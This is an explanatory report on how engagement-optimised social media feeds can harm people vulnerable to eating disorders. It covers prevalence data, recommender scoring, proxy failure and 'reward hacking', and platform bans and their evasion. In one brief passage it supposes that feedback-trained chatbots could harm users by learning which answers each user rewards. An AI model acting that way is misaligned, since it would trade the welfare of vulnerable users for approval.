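# Engagement-driven recommendation and harm to people vulnerable to eating disorders

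## What are pro-eating-disorder content and engagement-based recommendation?

Pro-eating-disorder content is material that promotes an eating disorder or presents one as a way of life. Engagement-based recommendation fills a social media feed by predicting which posts a person will watch, like or comment on, and showing those first. A person with an eating disorder may find it hard to look away from posts about food, weight and bodies, so the system tends to show them more. Some of these posts explicitly promote eating disorders, but much of the rest is ordinary dieting and fitness material that breaks no platform's rules and may do most viewers little harm.

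### The disorders

Eating disorders are psychiatric conditions that involve abnormal eating and a preoccupation with food, usually with distress about weight or shape. Ridout, Young and colleagues describe the main types in *Eating disorders*, a chapter of England's official survey of adult mental health. Anorexia nervosa combines a significantly low body weight, or clinically significant weight loss, with an intense fear of gaining weight and a disturbed view of one's body. In bulimia nervosa, a person binges repeatedly and then tries to compensate for the effect on their weight. Most people with bulimia stay in or near the normal weight range, so others may not notice the illness. Binge eating disorder also involves repeated binges, with a sense of lost control and marked distress, but no attempts to compensate. Doctors place many other patients in a residual category because their illness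 causes serious distress or impairment but does not meet every criterion for a named condition.

Subclinical disordered eating consists of habits, such as chronic dieting or obsessive monitoring of food, that do not meet the diagnostic criteria for an eating disorder but can lead to one. Barakat, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Risk factors for eating disorders*, describe a spectrum from "at risk" to full disorder. People often move along it slowly and unnoticed. In one study they cite, patients waited more than five years on average after their first symptoms before seeking treatment. A person with a relative who has had anorexia is 11 times as likely to develop it as someone with no family history. Childhood abuse, perfectionism, depression and exposure to a thin ideal are also associated with higher risk, though for many of these factors researchers have not yet shown causation.

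Estimates of how common eating disorders are depend heavily on the method used. In the English survey, from 2023/4, clinically trained interviewers assessed a sample of adults, and Ridout and colleagues estimate that 1.3% had a diagnosable eating disorder in the past year. Morris, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health in England*, call the survey the first to use a detailed clinical assessment to measure eating disorders in the general population. The estimate is still uncertain because it rests on 26 cases, with a margin of error from 0.8% to 2.2%. It is also probably too low, because the interviewers found another 13 people with an eating disorder whom the survey's initial questionnaire had missed, and the protocol required the researchers to exclude them.

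Many more people screen positive on that five-item questionnaire. In 2023/4, 9.1% of adults did, up from 6.4% in 2007, and among 16 to 24 year olds the share was about one in five. A positive screen only indicates that someone should have a proper assessment, and the tool's developers have warned against using it to measure prevalence. As a rough guide to scale, among a million users who resembled English adults, about 13,000 would have had a diagnosable disorder in the past year and about 91,000 would screen positive.

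Global figures are lower, partly because the best-known ones leave out common disorders. The Global Burden of Disease study, the usual source for worldwide health statistics, counted only anorexia and bulimia in its 2019 edition. Ridout and colleagues cite an estimate that adding binge eating disorder and the residual category would raise the global share from 0.2% of people to 0.7%. WHO's *Mental health of adolescents* (2025), which draws on a later edition, gives 0.4% for 15 to 19 year olds. Lifetime figures are higher. *Self-Reported Lifetime History of Eating Disorders and Mortality in the General Population* summarises a systematic review of 33 studies, which found that 8.4% of women and 2.2% of men have an eating disorder at some point, and that binge eating disorder (2.8% of women, 1.0% of men) is more common than anorexia or bulimia.

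Many of these people have no diagnosis. *Trajectories of Childhood Adversity and Eating Disorders in Adolescence*, a Danish study, found that fewer than 1% of the young people whose health records it covered had a diagnosed eating disorder. In a survey of part of the same population, about 2.5% reported symptoms that amounted to an undiagnosed eating disorder. So even a platform with access to medical records could not use them to find most of the people it might want to protect.

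Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, pooled 22 studies and found that patients died at about five times the rate expected for their age and sex. Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of the studies followed patients of specialist clinics, who are likely to be sicker than average. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* used records from English general practices, which reach a broader group. In those records, the death rate was about 3.5 times that of comparable people for anorexia and about twice for eating disorders as a whole. The records showed no clear increase for bulimia, but a large meta-analysis that Ridout and colleagues cite puts mortality in the disorders other than anorexia at roughly double the normal rate.

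### The range of content

Online communities that encourage eating disorders date from the 1990s. The early ones called themselves "pro-ana", short for pro-anorexia. According to *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), they framed anorexia as a lifestyle instead of an illness and encouraged members to continue with it. Despite bans in 2001 and 2012, such material persists on mainstream platforms in more diffuse forms.

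One common type is "thinspiration", images or text that glorify extreme thinness to motivate weight loss. "Fitspiration" is similar, but it presents an extremely lean or muscular body as the ideal and uses the language of health and training. There is also a large amount of ordinary diet and body content, such as before-and-after transformations, workout routines, and "what I eat in a day" videos, in which people record their meals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the label "eating-disorder-adjacent content" for body-focused or diet-related posts that may harm vulnerable viewers but mostly break no rules. People also post recovery content to support others who are trying to get well or to document their own attempt.

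These borders were already blurred by 2010. Borzekowski, Schenk and colleagues (2010), in *E-Ana and e-Mia*, systematically analyzed 180 active pro-eating-disorder websites. They found that 85% of the sites carried thinspiration and 83% gave overt suggestions on how to engage in disordered eating. Yet 38% also included recovery information or links, and few presented an eating disorder as a lifestyle choice. When the researchers rated each site for likely harm on a five-point scale, only 24% scored a four or a five. Rebecka Peebles, the senior author, explained the mixture in an interview for Digitale (2010), in *First large-scale analysis of pro-eating disorder websites conducted by Stanford/Hopkins researchers*. She said that many people with disordered eating want to get better on some days and have no interest in it on others, and that the websites reflected this.

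The same ambivalence is found in short videos. A recovery story that opens with a picture of the person at their most ill is both a testimony and, for some viewers, thinspiration. Griffiths and colleagues took the top 25 TikTok results for each of ten popular recovery hashtags and judged that half of the 250 posts contained pro-eating-disorder elements, such as weight comparisons or images that idealised thinness. One researcher led the coding, and identifying these elements is partly a matter of interpretation, so the 50% is best read as a large share, not a precise estimate.

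Whether a post is harmful depends on its context as much as its subject. Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, interviewed 12 professionals and held focus groups with 18 people who had had eating disorders. They used the interviews and earlier research to identify eight relevant categories of content: weight loss, weight-loss or performance drugs, recovery, cosmetic procedures, beauty tutorials, food and nutrition, exercise, and "body checking", in which people film or measure their own bodies. Few people would want to ban most of these outright. An exercise video with a wholesome caption may carry on-screen text that promotes an extreme diet, and a post showing someone's lunch can feed one viewer's fixation but leave another unaffected. The harm depends partly on who is watching, which a moderator cannot tell from the post alone.

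### How a feed works

In 2010, a person generally had to look for a pro-eating-disorder site or follow a link from someone who had. Early social media also relied on users' choices. In 2008, Facebook showed posts from friends, family and pages the user had chosen to follow, newest first. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) trace the shift away from this model in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*. A new TikTok user picks a few broad interests, and a full-screen video begins to play, usually from a stranger. Each upward swipe brings another video, without end. Users can still follow people, but the default screen shows a personalized stream from a recommender, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees.

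The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, explains that companies tune feeds to increase session length, engagement (likes, comments, watch time and so on) and return visits, because these measure the attention companies can sell to advertisers.

The mechanics are similar across the large platforms, though most keep the details to themselves. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception: it published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and has since released an updated version. According to X, the system begins by gathering candidate posts from two places, the accounts a user follows and a global pool of posts from everyone else. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions, such as liking the post,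 replying to it or sharing it. The software combines those estimates into a single score, with a weight for each action that reflects how much the company values it, and sorts the posts so that the highest scores come first. In simplified form:

score = (w₁ × P(like)) + (w₂ × P(comment)) + (w₃ × P(long watch)) − (w₄ × P("not interested"))

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each w is a weight. The minus sign means that a post loses points if the user seems likely to reject it. The platform records what the user does with each post, retrains the model on such records from all its users, and uses the retrained model to make the next predictions. On TikTok, where the average video lasts about 30 seconds, an hour of viewing yields reactions to 120 videos or more.

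No term in the formula measures whether a post benefited the user. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its designers or users care about.

Likes and comments are active signals because users intend them to express something. Passive signals are behaviour that users do not intend as feedback, such as how long a video stays on the screen, whether they replay it, or how fast they swipe it away. Passive signals are far more plentiful, because everyone who watches produces them and many people rarely like or comment. They are also more ambiguous, since a person may linger on a video out of pleasure, envy, worry or disgust.

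An example with invented numbers shows the difference this can make. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a long watch 0.5 and a "not interested" −2. For a certain user, a comedy clip has a 10% chance of a like, a 20% chance of a long watch and a 1% chance of a "not interested", so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. A body-transformation video has a 2% chance of a like, a 60% chance of a long watch and a 5% chance of a "not interested", so it scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.22. The system ranks the body-transformation video above the comedy clip, even though the user is less likely to like it and more likely to reject it.

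The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that an earlier version of Twitter's formula appeared to leave out the time a user spends paused on a post. It welcomed the omission, arguing that ranking by such behaviour amplifies material that people "can't help rubbernecking". Dwelling on a post was later included, according to dicemanorama's (2026) unofficial guide to the code that X released in May 2026. The guide lists 19 kinds of predicted action. Clicking and dwelling on a post are among those that raise its score, and blocking and reporting are among those that lower it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that the published material lacks information about the training data and the final model, so outsiders can see only an outline of the system.

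A system of this kind can sort people by their susceptibility to an eating disorder without any concept of one, simply by learning which posts hold which people's attention. It may also show the same people both recovery posts and pro-eating-disorder posts, which their makers would want to keep apart. Griffiths and colleagues obtained a month of TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders and found that those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Heavy users see more of everything, but the correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for total viewing. They suggest that both kinds of video hold the same people's attention, so a recommender offers one kind to people who show an interest in the other. The records don't show whether that is the cause, since some participants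 may have sought out both.

A feed that responds to how long people linger on videos is mostly a convenience for someone who lingers on cooking videos. But TikTok has been found to show people with eating disorders far more dieting and pro-eating-disorder material than it shows other people. This raises the harder question of how such a feed affects people when the content that holds their attention also harms them.

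## How can a recommender improve the average and still harm a minority?

A recommender can make the average user better off while badly harming a few, because it optimizes engagement, and more engagement can go with higher welfare in most people and lower welfare in others. Let Eᵢ(x) be how much user i engages when the feed shows them the posts x, and let Uᵢ(x) be how well off those posts leave them, including their health. A platform records E for every user every day but rarely measures U.

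Engagement is still a reasonable proxy for benefit in most people, who tend to watch more of what they enjoy, but the relationship needn't be the same in everyone. Suppose that for 99% of users, the correlation between how much a post engages them and how much it benefits them is 0.5. For the other 1% it is −0.5, so the posts that engage them most tend to harm them most. If engagement and benefit have the same average and spread in both groups, the correlation across everyone is 0.49, and an analyst who checked the proxy on the whole population would see almost no sign of the 1%.

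A recommender that improves the average while harming a minority does not fit the usual account of how proxies fail. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. For a feed, the base policy could be showing posts newest first. "Reward hacking" occurs when optimizing the proxy breaks that correlation and the system does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

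In the example above, if the true goal is average welfare, the optimized feed may well do better than the newest-first feed, in which case no reward hacking has occurred by this definition. But for the 1%, engagement was never a proxy for welfare, because the two were negatively correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the optimized system close to the base policy, and closer still when the correlation is weak. A company that used the pooled correlation of 0.49 to decide how close would be choosing a distance suited to the 99%.

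Medical researchers call a similar problem the surrogate paradox. Trials often measure a surrogate, such as tumour growth, because the outcome that matters, such as death, takes longer to observe. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a drug that suppressed irregular heart rhythms. Regulators approved it because patients with such rhythms were more likely to die of heart problems, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. The paradox can arise when a treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in different ones. The researchers estimate the risk of the paradox separately for different kinds of patient because a surrogate that works in one population can mislead in another.

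### Neglect and targeting

A system that optimizes an average can fail a minority through neglect or targeting. Neglect happens when the system applies the same policy to everyone and that policy suits the majority. With targeting, the system applies a separate policy to each person, and for some people the policy that best holds their attention is bad for them.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyze the neglect of minority groups in training. Their opening example is a speech recognizer that works well overall but poorly for people with minority accents. Training minimizes the average error, to which each group contributes in proportion to its size. If a minority makes up 1% of users, a change that raises its error rate by 10 percentage points still lowers the average error if everyone else's rate falls by slightly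 more than 0.1 points.

The problem can then get worse each time the model is retrained. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that users who get poor results are more likely to leave, so the next version of the model trains on fewer of them and serves them worse. In one simulation, two groups started equal in size, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Chance fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost vanished from the data.

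Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for the worst case across many possible reweightings of the data. In practice this puts extra weight on the examples the model handles worst, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on an autocomplete system by having crowdworkers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English, then used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention rose from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse.

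With targeting, by contrast, a personalized feed picks for each user i the posts with the highest predicted Eᵢ. Better predictions help the user when posts that raise Eᵢ also raise Uᵢ, but do more harm when those posts lower Uᵢ. The size of the harmed group hardly matters, because the feed would show its members much the same posts if they made up half the population. This harm can occur without anyone intending it. Chatbots trained on user feedback could cause the same kind of harm if they can detect which users reward which answers.

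Recommenders seem to harm people with eating disorders mostly by targeting them, rather than by neglecting them and giving them a feed made for other people. TikTok has shown them far more dieting and pro-eating-disorder material than it shows others. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, badly served users leave, but someone who can't look away from body-focused videos stays and supplies more data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such feedback loops favour fast, emotional reactions, including envy of idealized bodies, because these are easier to predict than considered judgements. Lerman supports this proposed mechanism with other people's findings but does not test it.

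Robust optimization gives more weight to users whose behaviour the recommender predicts poorly, but it may predict the behaviour of someone with an eating disorder very accurately. Giving more weight to these users' engagement could make their feeds worse for them. The method would help only if the error it minimized reflected their welfare.

A company can still neglect a minority through its scoring formula. Each user's ranking is personal, but the weight given to a long watch may be the same for everyone. If the company tries several weights and keeps the one with the best average result, it can choose one that suits most users but is bad for a few, such as people with eating disorders.

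### When impulse and judgement disagree

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how people come to watch more than they want to. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. The user in the model has an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and the paper treats system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants. The platform tries to maximize the user's utility but observes only how long sessions last, so the overuse in the model doesn't depend on greed.

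The user watches one item after another. Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, where spending the same time elsewhere is worth 1.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

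While system 2 is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − 1, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave but can't until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes one unit of time. So, for anyone who uses the platform at all:

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

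Moreishness raises engagement and lowers utility by the same amount. If v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains a utility of 5 from them. With p at 0.5, they watch 11 items on average and their utility is 4. With p at 0.8, they watch 14 and their utility falls to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the inner conflict differs from person to person, so these could be two people watching the same feed. A platform that assumed people watch only what they want would conclude that the person with the higher p liked the feed more.

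When p reaches five-sixths, engagement peaks at 15 items and utility is zero. Beyond that point, system 2 foresees a bad session and the user stays away. If a platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is close to the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer while providing less value per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when a short one would be enough.

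For eating disorders, though, the model probably understates the harm. In the model, an unwanted item only wastes the user's time, whereas a real video might also strengthen a disorder. System 2 also predicts correctly what a visit will bring, so no user expects to end up worse off than if they had never opened the app. But someone who is ill may not foresee the harm, or may not see it as harm. The model's users also never change, so it can't represent someone who becomes more vulnerable as they watch.

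### Does engagement show what people want?

An economist might object that if someone keeps choosing a certain kind of video, the simplest explanation is that they want it, and a company that overrules them for their own good is being paternalistic. Personalization also seems to have benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

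This is a good reason not to treat personalization as harmful in general. But Donnelly and colleagues measured consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from choices, so the estimate largely assumes that choices reveal what is good for people. By contrast, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures how much engagement recommendations add but makes no precise claim about welfare, because the same choices could have different explanations, each with different implications for welfare.

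People's choices have sometimes differed from the judgements they gave when researchers asked them directly. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes a study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, in which users were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected by the engagement-based ranking. Anwar and colleagues propose a recommender that estimates, for each item and user, "enrichment" (what the person gets out of the item) and "temptation" (its immediate pull). To separate the two, they assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. They say that their results suit YouTube or Netflix better than social feeds, where being shown a post almost guarantees consuming it. This lack of choice also weakens the objection, since a person whose feed plays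 the next video automatically has chosen very little.

People with eating disorders report that food videos can both help and harm them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Impact Ambivalence*, studied 23 people in South Korea with bulimia or binge eating disorder, then interviewed 22 people with eating disorders in more depth. In the first study, 16 of the 23 linked food media or delivery apps to their symptoms without being asked about them. Some used food videos to manage an urge to eat, but at other times the videos set off a binge. Participants would quit when they noticed the harm and return when they expected a benefit.

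The samples are small, and the research concerns food content rather than pro-eating-disorder posts. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that watch time measures a single settled preference. Some of the engagement did reflect a benefit, so a platform that treated all of it as harmful would take away something people use to cope.

Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. Someone with anorexia may calmly and sincerely want more dieting content, because the illness affects their considered judgement as well as their impulses. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the person's system 2 would then favour the harmful feed, and the person would report being satisfied with it in a survey. Calling the feed harmful in such a case is paternalistic, because it puts a view of the person's health above their stated wishes, and it needs clinical evidence of harm to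 justify it.

### Leaving something out of the objective

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that misinterprets a signal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models a system whose objective omits some of the attributes its designer cares about. All the attributes draw on a limited shared resource, so the system can always raise the included ones a little further by letting an omitted one fall.

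One of their examples is a recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designer puts only ad revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because the others are harder to measure.

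Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the measured pair, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. The system continues past that point because its objective still improves, and the designer would see an improvement at every step. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with the measured pair at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

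Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that total utility eventually becomes arbitrarily low under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

If the welfare of users with eating disorders is one of the omitted attributes, the result about such attributes is cause for concern, but only if that welfare competes with engagement. It does when body-focused posts keep these users more engaged than anything else the feed could show. If harmless posts engage them equally well, harming them does not increase engagement. Real recommenders also stop far short of the limit that the proofs describe.

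The result about total utility may never apply, because if the group is small and its losses are bounded, its welfare can drop to the minimum while the total stays high. This is arguably worse if a company watches the total, because nothing prompts it to intervene.

The remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest include preventing the system from affecting the attributes its objective omits, and having people revise the objective regularly, before the system does much damage. They would have to notice which attribute is falling.

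### What an average hides

Suppose that a change to a feed raises the wellbeing of 99% of users by 0.01 standard deviations and lowers that of the other 1% by 0.5. The average effect is

(0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.0099 − 0.0050 = +0.0049

Suppose a change to a recommender raises wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations for 99% of users and lowers it by 0.5 for the other 1%. Average wellbeing rises slightly, so the change looks like a small improvement. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the gain moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th, which they would never notice. The loss moves a typical person to about the 31st. Among a million users, 10,000 would suffer that loss. The loss could nearly double, to 0.99 standard deviations, before the average effect became negative.

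Better reporting of an experiment would not fully reveal how many users a change harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a test in which half of users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. Even unlimited data can't distinguish these cases, because no one can observe the same person under both designs at once. The share of users made worse off could therefore be anything from zero to 50%. Kallus derives the tightest possible bounds on that share and shows that they narrow as the analyst learns more about each user. For instance, if an identifiable group does worse on average under the new design, the design must have harmed at least some members of that group.

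*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that a subgroup's average can also hide differences among its members. An average loss of 0.5 among people with eating disorders could mean that everyone lost 0.5, or that half lost 1 and the rest lost nothing.

### How many users an experiment needs

Even a harm that an experiment could reveal in principle may be too diluted to see. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a standard rule for the number of users needed in each arm, meaning the group that gets the change and the group that doesn't:

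n = 16/d²

Here d is the average effect in standard deviations. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed.

In the simplest case, the change harms the vulnerable 1% of users by 0.5 and does nothing to anyone else. The average effect across all users is then 0.005, so the experiment needs 16/0.005², or 640,000, users per arm. Among the vulnerable users alone, the effect is 0.5 and 64 users per arm are enough. A company would find 64 of them among about 6,400 users.

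That assumes the label identifies vulnerable users perfectly. A label can miss some of them, so the company has to screen more people to find enough. It can also include people who aren't vulnerable, which dilutes the measured effect. The number of people required grows with the square of that dilution, so halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Label | Effect in labelled group | Labelled users needed per arm | Users to search per arm |
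|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone pooled | 0.005 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Perfect | 0.5 | 64 | 6,400 |
| Misses half the vulnerable users, no false positives | 0.5 | 64 | 12,800 |
| Finds them all, but half of those labelled are false positives | 0.25 | 256 | 12,800 |
| Finds 80%, wrongly labels 5% of everyone else | 0.07 | about 3,300 | about 57,500 |

Only 14% of the people flagged by the label in the last row are vulnerable, because the other 99% of users produce so many false positives. This figure is realistic, since roughly one in seven people who screened positive in the English survey had a diagnosable eating disorder. Even so, the label reduces the number of users to search by a factor of 11.

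If the other 99% gain 0.01, as in the earlier example, the pooled effect is +0.0049. More data without a label then makes the result more misleading, because an experiment with about 670,000 users per arm would probably show a statistically significant improvement. A very poor label would also mislead, since the labelled group would appear to benefit if fewer than about 2% of its users were vulnerable.

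A large platform can easily measure watch time in a test of a million users, but to measure wellbeing it has to ask them, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than logs of behaviour. If the platform searches through many subgroups, about one in 20 unaffected groups will appear to have changed by chance at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it is safer to decide in advance which group to examine. Medical records would miss most people vulnerable to eating disorders, so a platform has to infer who is vulnerable from behaviour or ask users directly, as Meta did when it surveyed teenagers about how Instagram made them feel about their bodies.

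## What happened when platforms banned pro-eating-disorder content?

For most of the past 25 years, platforms have tried to delete pro-eating-disorder content or make it harder to find, rather than work out which users it might harm. Their bans hid some of it from people who searched for it, but much of it survived. Some researchers argue that the bans backfired by making the communities more extreme or more isolated, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

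### The bans of 2001 and 2012

In July 2001, Yahoo hosted an estimated 115 pro-anorexia sites. On 26 July, the National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders, an American campaign group, wrote to Yahoo's chief executive asking the company to remove them. By 30 July, 21 had gone, according to Time's *Anorexia Goes High Tech*. Yahoo denied that the letter was the reason. A spokesperson said the company reviewed harmful material that people reported and removed it in extreme cases.

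AOL banned such sites too. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who coordinated a French research project on these communities, writes in *Banning pro-ana websites?* that site owners then moved to other hosts and kept second and third copies of their pages, because they didn't want to lose months of work. A ban could therefore increase the number of copies online.

By 2012, much of the pro-eating-disorder content was on social media. In February, HuffPost published *The Hunger Blogs*, an exposé of teenagers who shared thinspiration on the blogging platform Tumblr. Within about ten weeks, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced new rules on such content.

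Tumblr acted first, on 23 February. Time's *Tumblr Bans Pro-Eating Disorder and Other Self-Harm Blogs* reported that the company had considered leaving the blogs up with a warning and a helpline number but decided to prohibit them. Some users objected, including one quoted by Fox News who wrote that without the blogs "I'd probably be dead by now." The Bottom Line's *Tumblr Censors Self-Harm Blogs* reported that on 1 March, Tumblr promised not to act against blogs that discussed eating disorders, offered support or documented the writer's own experience. Many people with eating disorders post both prohibited and permitted material, so moderators still had to decide which blogs to prohibit.

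Some Tumblr bloggers had already moved to Pinterest, where users collect and share images. The Queen's Journal's *Pinterest makes progress* (2012) dates Pinterest's ban to 23 March. Instagram introduced its ban on 20 April and threatened to disable, without warning, accounts that encouraged eating disorders.

The three companies also changed what people saw when they searched for related terms. Tumblr displayed a help message, but users could scroll past it to the results. Orsini's *Pinterest warns users about eating disorders* reported that Pinterest later displayed a warning instead of results for at least one common term. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags (labels that users add to posts so that others can find them) and placed an advisory on other hashtags.

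The bans had obvious gaps from the start. Time's *Instagram Bans Thinspo Content* reported that a tag closely related to a blocked one still returned results, and that other websites displayed images that Instagram's search now hid. Still, the bans may have changed what some searches returned. When a journalist checked two pro-eating-disorder tags on Pinterest for BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Social Media "Thinspiration" Bans Are Actually Working Out*, most of the images encouraged or celebrated recovery.

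Later rules covered more kinds of content. In November 2018, Reddit banned several discussion forums that it considered pro-eating-disorder. Instagram barred graphic images of self-harm, even when people were describing their own struggles, because its advisers warned that the images could unintentionally promote self-harm. In 2019, Instagram and Facebook restricted advertisements for "miracle" diets, and in 2021 Pinterest became the first platform to ban all weight-loss advertising, according to MPR News' *Pinterest bans all weight loss ads* (2021). In May 2024, TikTok banned the promotion of disordered eating and dangerous weight-loss behaviour, and tightened the rules on what its main feed could show to under-18s.

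### Did Instagram's ban backfire?

The best-known evidence that the 2012 bans backfired comes from Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*. In late 2014, they collected public posts dating back to January 2011. Instagram blocked searches for many of the relevant tags, so they began with nine unblocked ones and noted which other tags people used alongside them. They discarded tags that were ambiguous or about recovery, then used the remaining 72 to gather 6.5 million posts.

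Instagram had blocked or put an advisory in front of 17 of the 200 most popular tags in those posts. The researchers searched for similar spellings, checked them by hand, and found 672 variants. Roughly 2.5 million posts contained at least one of the 17 tags or their variants.

Users altered the spelling of blocked tags to get around the ban, and the spellings grew more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags drew 15–30% more engagement than posts with the original tags, and their other tags more often concerned self-harm. Chancellor and colleagues concluded that the community was thriving despite the ban and that moderation may have made matters worse.

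The original study had no control group, so it could not show whether spellings would have changed without the ban. A follow-up, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), partly filled this gap by comparing the Instagram posts with 4,043 tweets from Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. Variant spellings appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of the tweets. After the ban, the share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. The platforms had somewhat different users, but this is good evidence that the ban led people to change their spelling.

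The rise in the share of tagged posts with variants is not evidence that people posted more. If users published 1,000 tagged posts a week before the ban, 300 of them with variants, and the ban cut the other 700 to 300, the share with variants would rise from 30% to 50% even though the total fell by 40%. Raw counts would also be hard to interpret because Instagram was growing so fast, from 1 million users to 15 million in 2011 alone, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014, so their data leave out anything that Instagram or its users had already deleted.

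Most of the 15–30% gap in engagement probably reflects who used the variants and how many tags they added. Stewart and colleagues found that people who stayed active for at least ten weeks were more likely to use variants than people who soon stopped posting. These longer-term users may also have had more followers, and so more likes on everything they posted. When the researchers compared posts by the same person and adjusted for the number of tags, using a variant made no significant difference to likes or comments. Spellings further from the original did get slightly more likes, but no more comments.

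Some variants weren't attempts at evasion. Stewart and colleagues counted how many characters a person would have to add, remove or replace to turn the original tag into each variant. Variants that differed by one character were by far the most common, appearing in 41% of posts, but two of the three most popular were the ordinary inflections "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders". Other variants were foreign-language words. Among variants that differed by four characters, two of the top three were versions of one code phrase, so the spread of that phrase may explain part of the trend towards complexity.

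Users tended to adopt variant spellings when their accounts first appeared in the data and return to standard spellings later. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong. They also raise the possibility that many apparent newcomers had opened new accounts after a ban and were trying to avoid another.

### Why blocking hashtags missed most of the content

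Blocking a hashtag stops people from finding posts by searching for that hashtag. It doesn't affect posts without hashtags, and people who follow the author of a tagged post can still see it in their feeds.

Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, therefore looked for accounts instead of tags. Instagram blocked tag searches but not searches for the same terms in usernames and profiles. Gerrard used these to find 74 public accounts and examined 1,612 of their posts. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics related to eating disorders and examined 20 posts from each of 50 accounts that the site then suggested. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts had a hashtag (35% on Instagram and 22% on Tumblr), so blocking every tag in the sample would still have missed 70% of the posts.

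Users recognized one another in other ways, such as by the wording of a profile or a certain style of image. A moderator with a few seconds to judge each post could easily miss these signals. Some users also stated in their profiles that they weren't promoting anything, which Gerrard interprets partly as a message to moderators.

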